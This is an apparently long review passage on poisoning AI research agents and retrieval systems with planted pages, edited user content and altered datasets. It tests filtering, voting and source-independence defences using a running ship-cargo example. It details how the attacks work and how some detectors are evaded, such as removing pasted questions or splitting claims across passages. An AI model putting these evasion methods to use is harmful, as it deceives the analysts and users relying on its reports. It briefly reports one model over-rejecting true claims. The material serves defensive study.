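The researchers also varied the supposed publisher and the format while keeping the false conclusion the same. The rate was 61.0% for documents that appeared to come from prestigious institutions and 46.2% for those from obscure ones. By format, it was 61.0% for research papers, 53.0% for blogs, 44.0% for news articles and 37.5% for social media posts. Gemini Deep Research was far more sensitive to the publisher, with rates of 54% for prestigious institutions and 8% for obscure ones. That sensitivity would protect only against a careless forger, because the prestigious institutions in the experiment were also fictitious. An intelligence officer who grades a source for reliability looks at its record, which is harder to fake than a publisher's name.

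The rate stayed between 64% and 67% whether the planted documents came first or last in the search results.

The false-conclusion rate is how often the agent retrieves a planted document multiplied by how often it then adopts the document's conclusion. With the Intern-S1-Pro model, WebThinker retrieved a planted document in 72% of tasks and adopted its conclusion in 76.4% of those, for a rate of 55%. DeerFlow's figures were 94% and 80.9%, for a rate of 76%. WebThinker's rate was lower mainly because it retrieved planted documents in fewer tasks, and it would lose most of that advantage if those documents ranked higher in search results.

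#### Defences with mixed results

Zhu and colleagues tried two defences on DeerFlow. One was an instruction to treat retrieved information as unverified until a primary source or independent reliable sources supported it. The other was a second agent that checked the finished report claim by claim and corrected it. The ranges cover the three models:

| Defence | False-conclusion rate |
|---|---:|
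| None | 60–76% |
| Instruction to verify | 37–57% |
| Second agent checks the report | 20–58% |
| Both | 15–62% |

The combination worked best for two of the models, but for Intern-S1-Pro it left the rate at 62%, higher than with either defence alone. The second agent searched the same contaminated material as the first, so it could find the forgery again and take it for confirmation, which is circular reporting within a single system.

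The models could recognise the forgeries when asked to. While preparing the test, the researchers had five models check each document using a search engine, and kept only those that all five judged false. Because the documents were selected this way, the unanimous verdicts do not measure how often models catch forgeries in general. But the three models that later powered the open agents were among the five, so each had already rejected the documents that often misled it in the middle of a long investigation.

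### Edited pages, altered datasets and steered plans

An attacker can plant false information without owning a website, by adding text to pages that accept public contributions. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, found that agents given different questions on the same topic often read the same few Reddit threads and other pages of this kind. In a simulation that left the real web unchanged, they added about 13 words to one such page per topic. The agents then mentioned a fictitious product or business in 22–37% of their reports, and in 38–51% when the search had returned the altered page.

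Those agents used GPT-4o-mini, a weak model by 2026 standards, but moderators of an online forum about medical supplements have reported real attempts at this kind of manipulation. Blocking user-edited sites prevents such manipulation, and it barely lowered automated quality scores in the one system the researchers tried. Those scores may not reflect the loss of first-hand accounts, though. For example, the only public description of the *Corvina*'s crates might be on a dockworkers' forum.

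False data can mislead an AI agent just as false text can. In *Distributed Denial of Science*, Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) altered real datasets on subjects such as hiring discrimination and self-driving cars, then made them available to AI research agents in repositories that looked public. Across 450 runs with Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the agents reported the planted finding without caveat in 49.6% of runs and noticed the manipulation in 6%. The attack worked about equally well whether the altered data contradicted a real effect or exaggerated it. Some agents that found both versions questioned the methods behind the genuine dataset and accepted the altered one.

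A structured audit reduced the attack's success rate to zero. The agent had to look for papers that cited the dataset, check signs of its reputation, compare it with related data, look for statistical anomalies, and consider whether someone had tampered with it. Telling the agent to act as a rigorous scientist, without the audit, left the rate at 16.7%. The audit was the most successful defence in these experiments, but it relied partly on finding crude flaws such as impossible values. Someone who altered a public archive of ship positions with the audit in mind could avoid such flaws, but would find it harder to make the altered data agree with every other archive.

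Attackers can also influence what an agent searches for. In *Security of Deep Research Agents*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) had agents compare fictitious products, one of which was clearly the best. Planted pages that praised an inferior product had little effect, because most other pages contradicted them. The researchers then planted a buying guide that recommended the usual products but introduced an invented measure of quality, as well as pages that showed the inferior product leading on that measure. Many agents searched for the new measure, and nearly all mentioned it in their reports. The agents never ranked the inferior product first without an attack, but with this one they did so in 16% of runs when honest pages were plentiful and in 28% when they were scarce.

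The *Corvina*'s owner could use the same trick by publishing a guide to how experts recognise arms shipments that includes an invented sign the *Corvina* lacks. The guide could mislead readers even if everything they later learned about the ship was true. Luo and colleagues found that an instruction to distrust poorly supported measures reduced the attack's success rate from 20.0% to 8.8% in two models. Without an attack, the instruction also reduced correct choices from 100% to 86%, largely because the agents declined to choose more often.

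Accurate documents can mislead an agent. In *Lazy Grounding*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) planted documents that correctly answered a slightly different question from the one the agent was asked. Accuracy fell by 5.9 percentage points on average and by as much as 17.3. An accurate report about the pumps the *Corvina* carried on its previous voyage might mislead an agent in this way.

### Do newer models resist better?

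The evidence on newer models is mixed. The single-passage attack by Zhurekbay and colleagues worked less often on GPT-5.5 than on GPT-5.2, and the other four attacks they tested were also less effective on the strongest models. But documents can still override GPT-5.5's own knowledge. In *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026), it answered 92–100% of questions correctly without documents, depending on the field. Outdated documents then misled it on 74 of 83 medical questions, but only 12 of 46 legal ones. These documents were genuine, so an attacker might only need to republish a superseded one.

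Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, tested ten agents, some using models as recent as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6. They planted 770 pages about fictitious brands, in three versions, among 72,039 real pages. The simplest version only asserted that the product was good. The second included the claim in an ordinary guide or ranking, and the most elaborate added certificates, test reports and customer feedback that seemed to support it.

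As the apparent support grew, the agents became worse at recognising false evidence. Telling them to be cautious made them check more, but checking rarely led them to abandon a false brand they had already accepted. They resisted better when they could search and open pages themselves than when the researchers supplied the retrieved pages all at once. In *DRNoise*, GPT-5.4 had done much better when it was given all the records, but those records always included the refutation.

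The evidence an AI agent can check claims against may matter more than the model it uses. Park, Choi and Nam (2026), in *Poisoned Playbooks*, planted false technical articles for AI agents that analyse software weaknesses. The agents almost always rejected a false claim if the code in front of them contradicted it, and almost always accepted one that nothing available could refute. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected some claims that the older Opus 4 had accepted, because it had more knowledge of the software, but it still accepted the claims that neither this knowledge nor the available material could settle.

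A better model may likewise know more about the *Corvina*'s owner, but it can't know what is in the hold this week. If every source it can find is false, it has little chance of learning the truth. In an experiment in *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026), agents accepted a false claim roughly 99% of the time when all ten search results were fabricated. Stronger models released since these experiments may check more persistently, but the same limit applies to them.

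### The Pravda network

Planted web pages have also misled chatbots outside the laboratory. Bi and colleagues describe a televised consumer investigation from March 2026, for which someone invented a fitness tracker called Apollo-9 and posted many fake reviews and rankings of it across the web. Several chatbots then listed it among their top recommendations. There were no genuine reviews of Apollo-9 to compete with the fake ones.

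The best-known political case is the Pravda network. In February 2024 the French government agency VIGINUM exposed a group of more than 190 websites that spread pro-Russian propaganda across Europe in several languages. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a multilingual language model, recounts that the network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. Investigators concluded that its main aim was apparently to flood the training data of language models, a tactic they call "LLM grooming", rather than to reach human readers. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, audited ten leading chatbots in 2025 and reported that they repeated the network's false narratives in about a third of their responses.

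That figure is a poor guide to how often an ordinary user would encounter the propaganda. NewsGuard chose narratives that the network was already spreading, and some of its prompts were leading questions or requests a propagandist might make. The audit also can't show whether a chatbot had learned a claim in training, found it through a live search, or picked it up from another site that carried the same story.

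Alyukov and colleagues disputed the grooming explanation later in 2025, in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*. In their audit of four chatbots, about 5% of responses repeated the false claims and 8% referred to sites in the network. The references appeared mainly where reliable outlets had published little on the subject. The researchers concluded that the chatbots were filling gaps in the available information, and found little evidence that the network had manipulated the models themselves. Their audit was small, and its different questions and chatbots probably explain part of the difference from NewsGuard's result.

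Later studies have not settled the argument, partly because they measured other things. NewsGuard's August 2025 audit found false claims in about 35% of chatbots' responses, but it included falsehoods from all sources. In October 2025 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group in London, reported that almost a fifth of chatbots' answers about the war in Ukraine cited sources linked to the Russian state, and that loaded questions produced more such citations. Those sources extend far beyond the Pravda network, and a chatbot can cite a source without endorsing it.

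The best defence depends on which explanation is right. If the network works mainly through training, developers can remove its pages from their training data, as *TildeOpen LLM* did by excluding domains under EU sanctions. A chatbot could still find the same pages through a live search. If the network mainly exploits gaps in the available information, blocking known sites still helps, but another forger can fill the same gap from a new site.

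The gap explanation fits the experiments better. Steering an agent's research plan worked more often when honest pages were scarce, and agents accepted claims they could not refute. This is a problem for intelligence services, which are most likely to need an agent's help where reliable sources are scarce, such as with an obscure company, a remote port or the first hours of a crisis. An analyst should therefore ask how much material the search found and who could have written it. If the search finds six pages about the *Corvina*'s cargo and the ship's owner could have arranged five of them, the agent's conclusion deserves little confidence, however many citations it has.

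## Filtering retrieved documents and limiting the weight of each

When a search returns a few forgeries among mostly genuine documents, software can try to counter them before the model writes its answer. Some defences use only the retrieved documents. A filter removes passages that look suspicious, while an aggregation method keeps every passage but limits how much any one can change the answer.

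### Looking for odd text

Many filters rely on perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model. Some attackers add strings of strange tokens to a page to raise its search ranking, and those strings have high perplexity. Attacks written in ordinary prose do not have this telltale sign. Zhang and colleagues simulated an attack that added short recommendations to the text that agents retrieved from Reddit and other user-edited sites. They tested three lightweight detectors on 300 altered snippets and 300 clean ones, and the AUCs were only 0.62 to 0.68, where 0.5 is chance. The altered text was also more predictable than the honest comments, so a filter that removed high-perplexity text would have removed the wrong snippets.

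Checking the finished reports for anomalies didn't work either. The planted text changed so little that a manipulated report resembled the clean report on the same question more closely than clean reports on the same topic resembled one another. The researchers estimated that screening every retrieved page with a language model would add 33–61% to the number of model calls, but they didn't estimate how much the screening would catch.

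More elaborate filters combine several signals. The filter in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) looks for passages whose two halves differ unusually in predictability, or whose similarity to the question is abnormal. On one set of factual questions, five variants of the filter missed between 5.5% and 30.5% of planted passages and wrongly removed between 4% and 40% of legitimate ones. The paper also reports that the filter remained effective against two adaptive attacks, in which GPT-4 or human writers reworded the planted passages to look ordinary.

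Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, found a much simpler way to evade Cheng and colleagues' filter. The published code for PoisonedRAG, the attack that many researchers use to test their defences, pastes the target question at the start of every planted passage. A crude check for passages that contain the question word for word caught all of them and wrongly flagged 2.5% of honest passages. When Kumar and Sahaym deleted only the pasted question, the search still returned 93% of the planted passages, but their version of the filter missed 76% of them, up from 19%.

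Of the 21 published evaluations surveyed, at least 8 used passages with the question pasted in. Twelve gave no false-alarm rate for the setting at which the filter would run, so a reader can't tell how many legitimate documents it would discard.

A filter can have a high AUC and still miss almost every planted passage. Kumar and Sahaym padded planted medical passages with shuffled words until they were as long as genuine ones. A filter they had trained themselves still had an AUC of 0.95, because it usually ranked planted passages as more suspicious than genuine ones. But the scores of 98.6% of the planted passages had fallen below its alarm threshold, so it missed them. Resetting the threshold to allow 5% false alarms cut the misses to 32%. An attacker who could test up to 500 rewordings of each passage got 97.7% of the passages past the same filter. These tests used only 40 questions per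 subject and mostly the researchers' own versions of other people's filters, so the exact rates may not carry over to other systems.

Other defences have held up only somewhat better against attackers who know how they work. Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Stealth Lens*, remove passages that draw an unusual share of the model's attention, the internal weighting that determines how much each part of the input affects the next word. Adaptive attacks on this filter succeeded 22% of the time on average and 35% at most, and each took a lot of computing time. *InceptionRAG* (2026) describes an attack that spreads the false claim across several passages so that none stands out. Two planted passages among ten made Gemini 2.0 Flash give the attacker's answer 88–90% of the time without a defence, and the attack remained effective against the attention filter. The first layer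 of another defence, *TriShieldRAG* (2026), failed against the mildest adaptive attack its developers could devise.

### Tracing an answer to the passages behind it

However ordinary a planted passage looks, it has to affect the answer to be of any use to the attacker. TRACE, a method from Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, searches for that effect. It takes a stock opening, "Yes, the answer is:", and calculates for every token in a passage

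I(xᵢ) = ‖∇ₓᵢ log P(y | x₁, …, xₙ)‖

where xᵢ is the token's vector and y is the opening. A high score means that a small change to the token would greatly change the probability that the model begins its reply this way. TRACE collects the highest-scoring words in each passage, ignoring common words and those in the question, and keeps the ones that recur across several passages. It then repeats the calculation with each recurring word in place of the stock opening, and raises an alarm if influential words recur again.

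With balanced settings, TRACE detected 88% of attacks and raised false alarms on 13% of clean searches. It identified at least part of the attacker's intended answer in 81% of attacks, which would give an investigator a useful lead. But it can't reliably distinguish a coordinated lie from honest agreement. Its false-alarm rate was 39% on 17 clean searches where at least three passages supported the correct answer.

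Even a 13% false-alarm rate is high when attacks are rare. If an adversary has tampered with one search in 1,000, TRACE will raise about 150 false alarms for every attack it detects. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend it for a first screening, not for blocking documents automatically. TRACE also needs access to the model's internal calculations, which customers of commercial models usually lack, and Chen and colleagues have not shown that it can detect an attack that uses only one planted document.

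A simpler approach is to remove one passage at a time and see whether the answer changes. Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026), in *RAGuard*, score passage i by

Aᵢ = (1 − sᵢ) + 0.5 · max(0, ΔHᵢ)

where sᵢ is the similarity between the answers with and without the passage, and ΔHᵢ is how much the model's uncertainty falls when the passage is gone. The system discards the passage with the highest score and answers again. No attack succeeded against it in their tests, but the attacks were weak, succeeding at most 10% of the time without a defence, and did not include PoisonedRAG. With five passages, scoring takes six model runs instead of one.

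The adversary can defeat this method by planting two passages that agree, since removing either one leaves the other to support the false answer. Kumar and colleagues call this the method's central weakness. They propose removing passages one after another, but have not measured how well that works.

Their method can also flag an honest passage that contains a fact found nowhere else. If one dockworker's post is the only evidence of missile parts on the *Corvina*, removing it will change the answer more than removing any other passage. Adding TRACE would catch some attacks that this method misses, but the combination would raise false alarms both when honest sources agree and when one honest source reports something the others don't.

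### Giving each passage one vote

Aggregation methods limit the influence of a forged document without having to identify it. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced this approach, called "isolate-then-aggregate", with a system named RobustRAG. The model answers from each passage separately, and a program combines the answers. A planted passage can then affect the answer drawn from it, but not how the model reads the other passages.

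Suppose an analyst asks which port the *Corvina* last visited, and the search returns ten passages. Read separately, eight give Varna and two give Constanța, a margin of six votes. If the ship's owner replaces one of the Varna passages with a forgery, Varna loses a vote and Constanța may gain one, so each replacement reduces the margin by at most two. After two replacements Varna still leads by at least 6 to 4, but three can force a 5–5 tie. In general, if the leading answer has v₁ votes and the runner-up has v₂, r replacements cannot change the answer as long as

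v₁ − v₂ > 2r

This bound is certified, meaning it holds regardless of what the forged passages say or how well the attacker knows the method. An adaptive attacker therefore has to use more forged passages or bypass the vote.

An analyst who sees only the final vote can use the same arithmetic. If Varna wins 8 to 2 and no more than two of the ten passages are forged, replacing the forged passages with honest ones would not have changed the winner. The winner could still be wrong, because eight honest websites can repeat the same mistake.

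Xiang and colleagues refine the bound by using the search ranking. New forgeries push the lowest-ranked passages out of the top ten, so a program can calculate which votes would disappear. If both Constanța passages were among the bottom three, three forgeries would replace those three passages, and Varna would still win 7 to 3.

Counting votes is harder when answers are sentences, because "Varna" and "she sailed from Varna on Tuesday" should count as the same vote. One version of RobustRAG therefore extracts keywords from each answer and counts each keyword once per passage. It discards rare keywords and has the model write a final answer from the rest, without showing it the passages again. To certify an answer, a program finds the keywords that an attacker could add to or keep off the final list, generates an answer for every combination of them, and takes the worst. With more than 15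 such keywords, there are too many combinations to check, so the program treats the question as having no guarantee.

On a set of questions about recent news, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly without an attack, and it could guarantee correct answers to 38% even under the worst possible forgery. Ordinary retrieval answered 69% correctly and could guarantee none. Real attacks did less damage than the worst case allows. They succeeded over 90% of the time without the defence and about 10% of the time with it. Most of the evaluation assumed one planted passage among ten.

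### Contradictions, averages and fragments

Reducing each answer to keywords loses information, especially in longer answers. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) keeps the separate answers and uses a second model to check every pair for contradictions. It then finds the largest set of passages whose answers don't contradict one another, breaking ties in favour of passages that rank higher in the search. The language model reads that set together and writes the final answer.

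They tested GPT-4o-mini with ten passages, one of which contained an injected instruction. The figures are the percentage of factual questions answered correctly and a quality score out of 100 for short biographies:

| Method | Questions: no attack | Questions: top passage attacked | Questions: bottom passage attacked | Biographies: no attack | Biographies: top passage attacked | Biographies: bottom passage attacked |
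|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No defence | 66.6 | 31.2 | 41.0 | 81.0 | 65.6 | 9.8 |
| RobustRAG | 60.4 | 57.6 | 59.4 | 61.2 | 60.4 | 61.4 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 66.0 | 59.6 | 65.4 | 80.1 | 77.9 | 79.0 |

RobustRAG's scores barely fell under attack, but using it lowered biography scores by 20 points when there was no attack. ReliabilityRAG lowered scores by almost nothing without an attack and did better than RobustRAG under attack, but it needs more computation. For ten passages, it requires up to ten separate answers, 45 comparisons and a final answer, while RobustRAG skips the comparisons. In Kumar and Sahaym's tests, a version of the contradiction check took about seven seconds per question on a desktop computer without a graphics processor.

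ReliabilityRAG's guarantee is weaker than one based on counting votes. Shen and colleagues prove that the chosen set is very likely to contain no planted passage if the attacker controls at most a fifth of the passages, the number of passages is large, and the contradiction model makes few mistakes. With eight honest passages, the proof requires that the model wrongly flags a contradiction in fewer than about 6% of honest pairs, a limit that falls as the number of passages grows. The model they used was wrong about 9% of the time on a standard test of ordinary sentences and 30% of the time on a deliberately difficult one. Those tests differ from ReliabilityRAG's task, but the error rates are reason enough to rely more on ReliabilityRAG's measured results than on the theorem.

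Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRA-RAG*, avoid generating a separate answer for each passage. Their program forms every possible group of n passages from the K retrieved, and represents each group by a vector. It finds the smallest region that contains more than half of these vectors, then builds the model's input from the group at its centre. If ε passages are planted, most groups contain only honest ones when

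C(K − ε, n) > ½ C(K, n)

where C(K, n) is the number of ways to choose n passages from K. With ten passages in pairs, two forgeries leave 28 of the 45 pairs clean, but three leave only 21. With groups of three, even two forgeries are too many, because only 56 of the 120 groups are clean.

With a fifth of the retrieved passages poisoned, PRA-RAG answered 71% of questions correctly on one dataset, and the attack succeeded 1% of the time. But the proof only limits how far the combined vector can move, so the answer could still change. Two passages about the same ship in the same port may have very similar vectors even if one lists the cargo as pumps and the other as missiles. Tan and colleagues' argument that the central group is honest also assumes that planted and honest passages are far enough apart, which a careful forger would try to prevent.

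*RAGPart & RAGMask* (Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess et al., 2025) describes RAGPart, a defense that acts before the language model reads anything. It splits every document into fragments, converts each into a vector, and averages the vectors in different combinations. A document's fragments usually have similar vectors, so the averages still represent a legitimate document well, while a few words planted to attract the search have less effect on them. The program searches with each combination and keeps the documents that come up most often. This requires no extra language-model calls, but the index grows quickly. Five fragments averaged in combinations of three produce ten vectors per document.

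The mathematical guarantee that RAGPart borrows from earlier work holds only if the search returns a single document, which is too few for most questions. RAGPart made several attacks less successful, including one its developers built to test it. In these experiments, however, the attacker added words to irrelevant documents to make them appear in the search results. An article about the *Corvina*'s pumps is relevant throughout, so averaging its fragments would not push it down the ranking.

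### Evidence scattered across documents

Voting works badly when no single passage contains the answer, as Pathmanathan and colleagues point out in their criticism of RobustRAG. In the supplier task from *DRNoise*, the agent had to combine vendor codes, certificate dates and delivery times. A model that reads only one of those records should reply "I don't know", and both RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG exclude such replies from the vote. The planted trade review, which names a supplier, could then win with the only vote counted.

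RobustRAG's keyword threshold would not prevent this, because the threshold drops when fewer passages give an answer. Requiring at least three votes would stop a lone forgery but would make the system abstain on most questions of this kind. That is a serious drawback for intelligence services, which often have to piece an answer together from scattered records.

The program could let the model read several passages at a time, but this leaves fewer votes. If ten passages form five groups of two and all five groups agree, the bound tolerates two forgeries. With two groups of five, it tolerates none. Even then, the records that belong together may end up in different groups.

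### Trusted sources and obscure subjects

ReliabilityRAG gives more weight to higher-ranked passages because search companies have spent two decades fighting attempts to manipulate their rankings. For larger searches, it draws 20 random samples of two passages each from the top 50, and each passage is 10% less likely to be drawn than the one above it. The top passage appears in about 19% of samples and the bottom one in about 0.1%.

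This works well unless the attacker's page ranks first. With Mistral-7B, a small open model, accuracy on recent-news questions was 72% both without an attack and when the attacker controlled the bottom passage, but fell to 54% when the attacker controlled the top one. Shen and colleagues also report that accuracy held up reasonably well with 40% of the passages corrupted, but those were the lowest-ranked passages, which together have less than 4% of the total weight under the scheme described above.

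The shipping line's own website could easily rank first in a search for the *Corvina*. A service could replace search rank with its own source grades, or with reliability scores based on how often sources agree, but an adversary could then buy a trade journal that had earned a good grade honestly and gain the extra weight given to its articles.

Voting fails when the adversary has written most of what the search finds. If five of six pages about the *Corvina*'s cargo come from the owner, "pumps" wins 5 to 1. The certified bound then protects the owner's answer, because replacing one forgery with an honest page would not change the result. Xiang and colleagues accept this limit, arguing that even a person relying only on the retrieved passages couldn't answer accurately unless useful honest ones outnumbered the malicious ones.

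Kumar and Sahaym's tests of the contradiction check behind ReliabilityRAG suggest that it can fail badly near that limit. With up to five planted passages among ten, the check missed 79–100% of them and discarded 19–53% of the honest ones. The theorem covers at most two forgeries in ten, so these results do not refute it, but the attack in PoisonedRAG succeeded with five, and a shipowner could plant that many cheaply.

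A program could instead group passages by who might have written them. If the owner's five pages shared one vote, the result would be a 1–1 tie, and the system could abstain. But the owner can easily make five websites look like five publishers, and removing copies does little if the owner rewords each article. A duplicate filter in the same study missed 68% of planted passages, and 99% once they no longer shared the pasted question. To learn that one company is behind all five sites, the service needs evidence from outside the articles, such as domain registrations or company records.

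## Checking conclusions against independent sources

Agreement between sources is evidence only if they could have disagreed, so it matters who is behind each one. If two strangers describe the same ship at the same pier, they probably both saw it, since two mistaken people would be unlikely to make the same mistake. Circular reporting, in which several sources repeat one original report, adds no evidence because the copies would agree whether the original was right or wrong.

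### What three reports are worth

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that the *Corvina* will unload at Mersin instead of its declared port. Three sources then report that it will. Each has an 80% chance of reporting this if it is true and a 20% chance if it is false, so each report is four times as likely if the claim is true. By Bayes' rule, one report multiplies the odds by 4, from 1:9 to 4:9, which is a probability of 31%.

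If the three sources are independent, the analyst can multiply the odds by 4 three times, which raises them from 1:9 to 64:9, or a probability of 88%. If the second and third sources copied the first, their reports would have appeared whether or not the claim was true, so the probability stays at 31%, the same as after the first report.

The shipowner may also control all three sources and want the service to watch the wrong port. Suppose there is a 5% chance of this if the claim is false. Then:

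- P(three reports | true) = 0.8³ = 0.512
- P(three reports | false) = 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.2³ = 0.0576

The three reports together are now only 8.9 times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false, down from 64 times, and the probability that the claim is true is 50%.

More reports through the same channels can't solve this problem. However many arrive, there is at least a 5% chance of seeing them all if the claim is false, so they can't multiply the odds by more than 1/0.05 = 20, which would put the probability at 69%. In this example the probability never gets that high, because honest sources sometimes miss things, so a long run of agreement becomes suspicious. A fourth report through a channel the owner might also control lowers the probability to 47%. If 14 such channels all report the diversion, it is less likely to be real than before any reports arrived.

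Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found the same pattern in police line-ups. They used witnesses' error rates from earlier experiments and assumed a 50% initial chance of guilt and a 1% chance that the line-up was biased against the suspect. Under these assumptions, no number of unanimous witnesses could make guilt 95% certain. They note that ancient Jewish law recognised this problem by requiring the court to acquit a defendant in a capital case if all the judges found him guilty.

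A fourth report from someone the owner can't control would raise the probability from 50% to 80%. Learning more about the first three sources would also help. If company records reduced the chance of common control from 5% to 1%, the first three reports alone would give a probability of 76%, but if the records raised that chance to 20%, the probability would be only 22%. An analyst may therefore learn more by investigating who controls the existing sources than by collecting another report through them. Nobody can measure the chance of common control precisely, so the analyst should check whether the conclusion holds across a range of values.

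### Copies that look like confirmations

An AI system that sees only the text of the reports can't reliably tell whether they are independent, and Bara (2026) proved in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* that no rule can. Suppose two sources that are each right 70% of the time both say "yes" to a question with even odds. The answer is 70% likely to be "yes" if one copied the other and about 84% if they are independent. Since the reports look the same in both cases, any rule that turns them into one probability must be wrong by at least 7 percentage points in one of the cases.

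Bara also had a small language model estimate invented companies' revenue from short memos. A program combined the estimates into a range that was supposed to contain the true figure 95% of the time. With one estimate, the range contained the true figure 94% of the time. With 32 estimates from the same memo, which the program treated as independent, that fell to 26%. The problem disappeared when 16 estimates came from 16 different memos.

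Rereading a document can still add something, because one reading may catch what another missed. If m reports have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they are worth about

m / (1 + ρ(m − 1))

independent reports. Bara's measurements imply a correlation of about 0.81, so the 32 readings were worth about 1.2 independent ones.

Copying is common in ordinary news. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) found that 18.9% of 200,000 English-language articles had a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because many copies were missing from the sample. Most of the genuine matches they examined were news-agency stories, articles shared between papers with the same owner, or licensed content.

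They then gave four models false claims about invented people and recorded the share that each model accepted:

| Model | One report | Three copies from different outlets | Three copies with a note that they share one source |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

The first two models treated copies as confirmation, and the warning had little effect on them. Gemini 2.5 Pro overcorrected after the warning and also rejected every true claim about invented people, although three copies are at least as good evidence as the single report it often accepted. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, a 2026 paper, reports a related problem in medicine, where models give too much weight to several publications about one trial even when they can identify the shared origin.

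Removing the copies before the model reads them works better than a warning. Metales and colleagues inserted claims into a stream of 15,084 real articles and showed the models only one report from each group of copies. The share of lies that phi4 accepted fell from 57–67% to 9% for exact copies and 14% for copies that an AI model had reworded. It fell only to 34% when the rewording added invented details. Both models tested also accepted fewer true claims, by 2.4 and 10 percentage points.

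Comparing wording missed every reworded copy, so the researchers looked for names and numbers that were not in the earlier article. This check caught 81–91% of ordinary AI rewrites, but only 17% of the articles that journalists had written from a shared source and added to. It does not protect against sources that agree on a lie without copying each other. For example, the *Corvina*'s owner could brief five writers separately and let each choose their own words.

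### Estimating reliability from agreement

Sources that report on many questions leave a record of how often they agree. The Dawid–Skene method, which dates from 1979, uses this record to estimate both the right answers and the reliability of each source. It gives source d a table, M_d[k, o], of the probability that it reports o when the truth is k. A typical version works as follows:

1. It takes the majority answer to each question as provisionally true.
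2. It fills in each source's table by comparing the source's answers with these provisional truths.
3. It recalculates the probability of each answer k as proportional to P(k) × ∏ M_d[k, o_d], where o_d is what source d reported.
4. It repeats the second and third steps until the results settle.

A source that often contradicts reliable sources loses influence. The multiplication in the third step assumes that the sources err independently, which *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls debatable. An adversary who controls several sources deliberately violates this assumption by coordinating their errors.

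Truth discovery applies the same idea to conflicting websites and databases. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2015), in *Data Fusion*, estimate the accuracy A of each source and multiply the odds of any answer it gives by nA / (1 − A), where n is the number of possible wrong answers. With five possible wrong answers, the multiplier is about 162 for a source that is 97% accurate, 7.5 for one that is 60% accurate, and 3.3 for one that is 40% accurate. The first source therefore outweighs the other two even when they agree on a different answer.

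Dong and colleagues also detect copying by looking for shared mistakes. A question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones, so two independent sources will often both be right but seldom make the same error. Suppose two ship registers are each 80% accurate and every entry has ten possible wrong values. If the registers are independent, both give the correct value for an entry 64% of the time and the same wrong value 0.4% of the time. If the second copies 80% of its entries from the first, these figures become 77% and 16%. Copying therefore makes a shared correct value only 1.2 times as likely, but a shared error 40 times as likely and two shared errors about 1,600 times as likely.

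The method counts only the part of each source's vote that probably wasn't copied from another source. In a test of who wrote various computer-science books, using listings from 877 online bookshops, simple voting was right for 71 of 100 books. Accounting for each source's accuracy raised this to 79, accounting for copying raised it to 83, and using both raised it to 87. The gain is useful, but the bookshops were careless and had no reason to coordinate their errors, so the test does not show how well the method works against coordinated deception.

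*A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) points out that looking for shared errors fails to reveal copying when sources copy from a good source, because they then have few errors in common. An adversary could run five websites that carry accurate shipping news for years and share only the lie about the *Corvina*.

#### When most sources are corrupted

Suppose three of four sources repeat the owner's lies on 50 questions. The Dawid–Skene method starts by treating the majority answers as correct, so it scores the three lying sources as accurate and the honest source as unreliable. It then gives the honest source less weight, and each repetition of these steps makes the mistake harder to undo.

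Copy detection fails for the same reason. Once the method has classified the lies as true, the three liars appear to share only true answers, which is not suspicious. Dong and colleagues warn that a heavily copied source can dominate the first round in this way, so they check for copying from the start. But they also assume that every source is more likely to give the right answer than any particular wrong one. Certified voting has a similar limit because its guarantee covers only a small number of forgeries.

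When three sources agree and a fourth contradicts them, analysts can't tell from the answers alone which side is lying, even with better statistics. To find out, analysts need some questions with known answers, or evidence that the three sources did not supply.

### Four detection tools and a separate check

In *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools*, Zhang (2026) tested the value of such outside evidence. Four tools examined records of network traffic and labelled each one as normal or suspicious, and three also named the type of attack. Zhang then made one, two or three of the tools give the same wrong answer, reporting attacks as normal traffic and normal traffic as an attack. Small open language models read each tool's label and its stated confidence, then gave a verdict or abstained.

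In some runs, the models also received the result of a separate check on the raw traffic. It compared each record x with up to 20,000 known examples of each type of traffic y and calculated

T(x, y) = (distance to the nearest example of any other type) / (distance to the nearest example of type y)

A score above 1 supports type y. The corrupted tools could not affect this score because it came from the traffic itself. The check tested the tools' proposed answers and was not counted as a vote alongside them. The model received the result only if the tools disagreed enough or the check contradicted them.

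The table gives the share of correct verdicts, counting abstentions as errors. Ranges cover different models or kinds of corruption.

| Method | No tools corrupted | One | Two | Three |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Majority vote | 1.00 | 0.71–0.72 | 0.28–0.31 | 0.00 |
| Dawid–Skene | 1.00 | 0.87–1.00 | 0.45–0.84 | 0.00 |
| Language models without the check | 0.97–1.00 | 0.50–0.88 | 0.16–0.42 | 0.00–0.13 |
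| Language models with the check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89–0.92 | 0.84–0.88 |
| Fixed rule with the check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80–0.83 |
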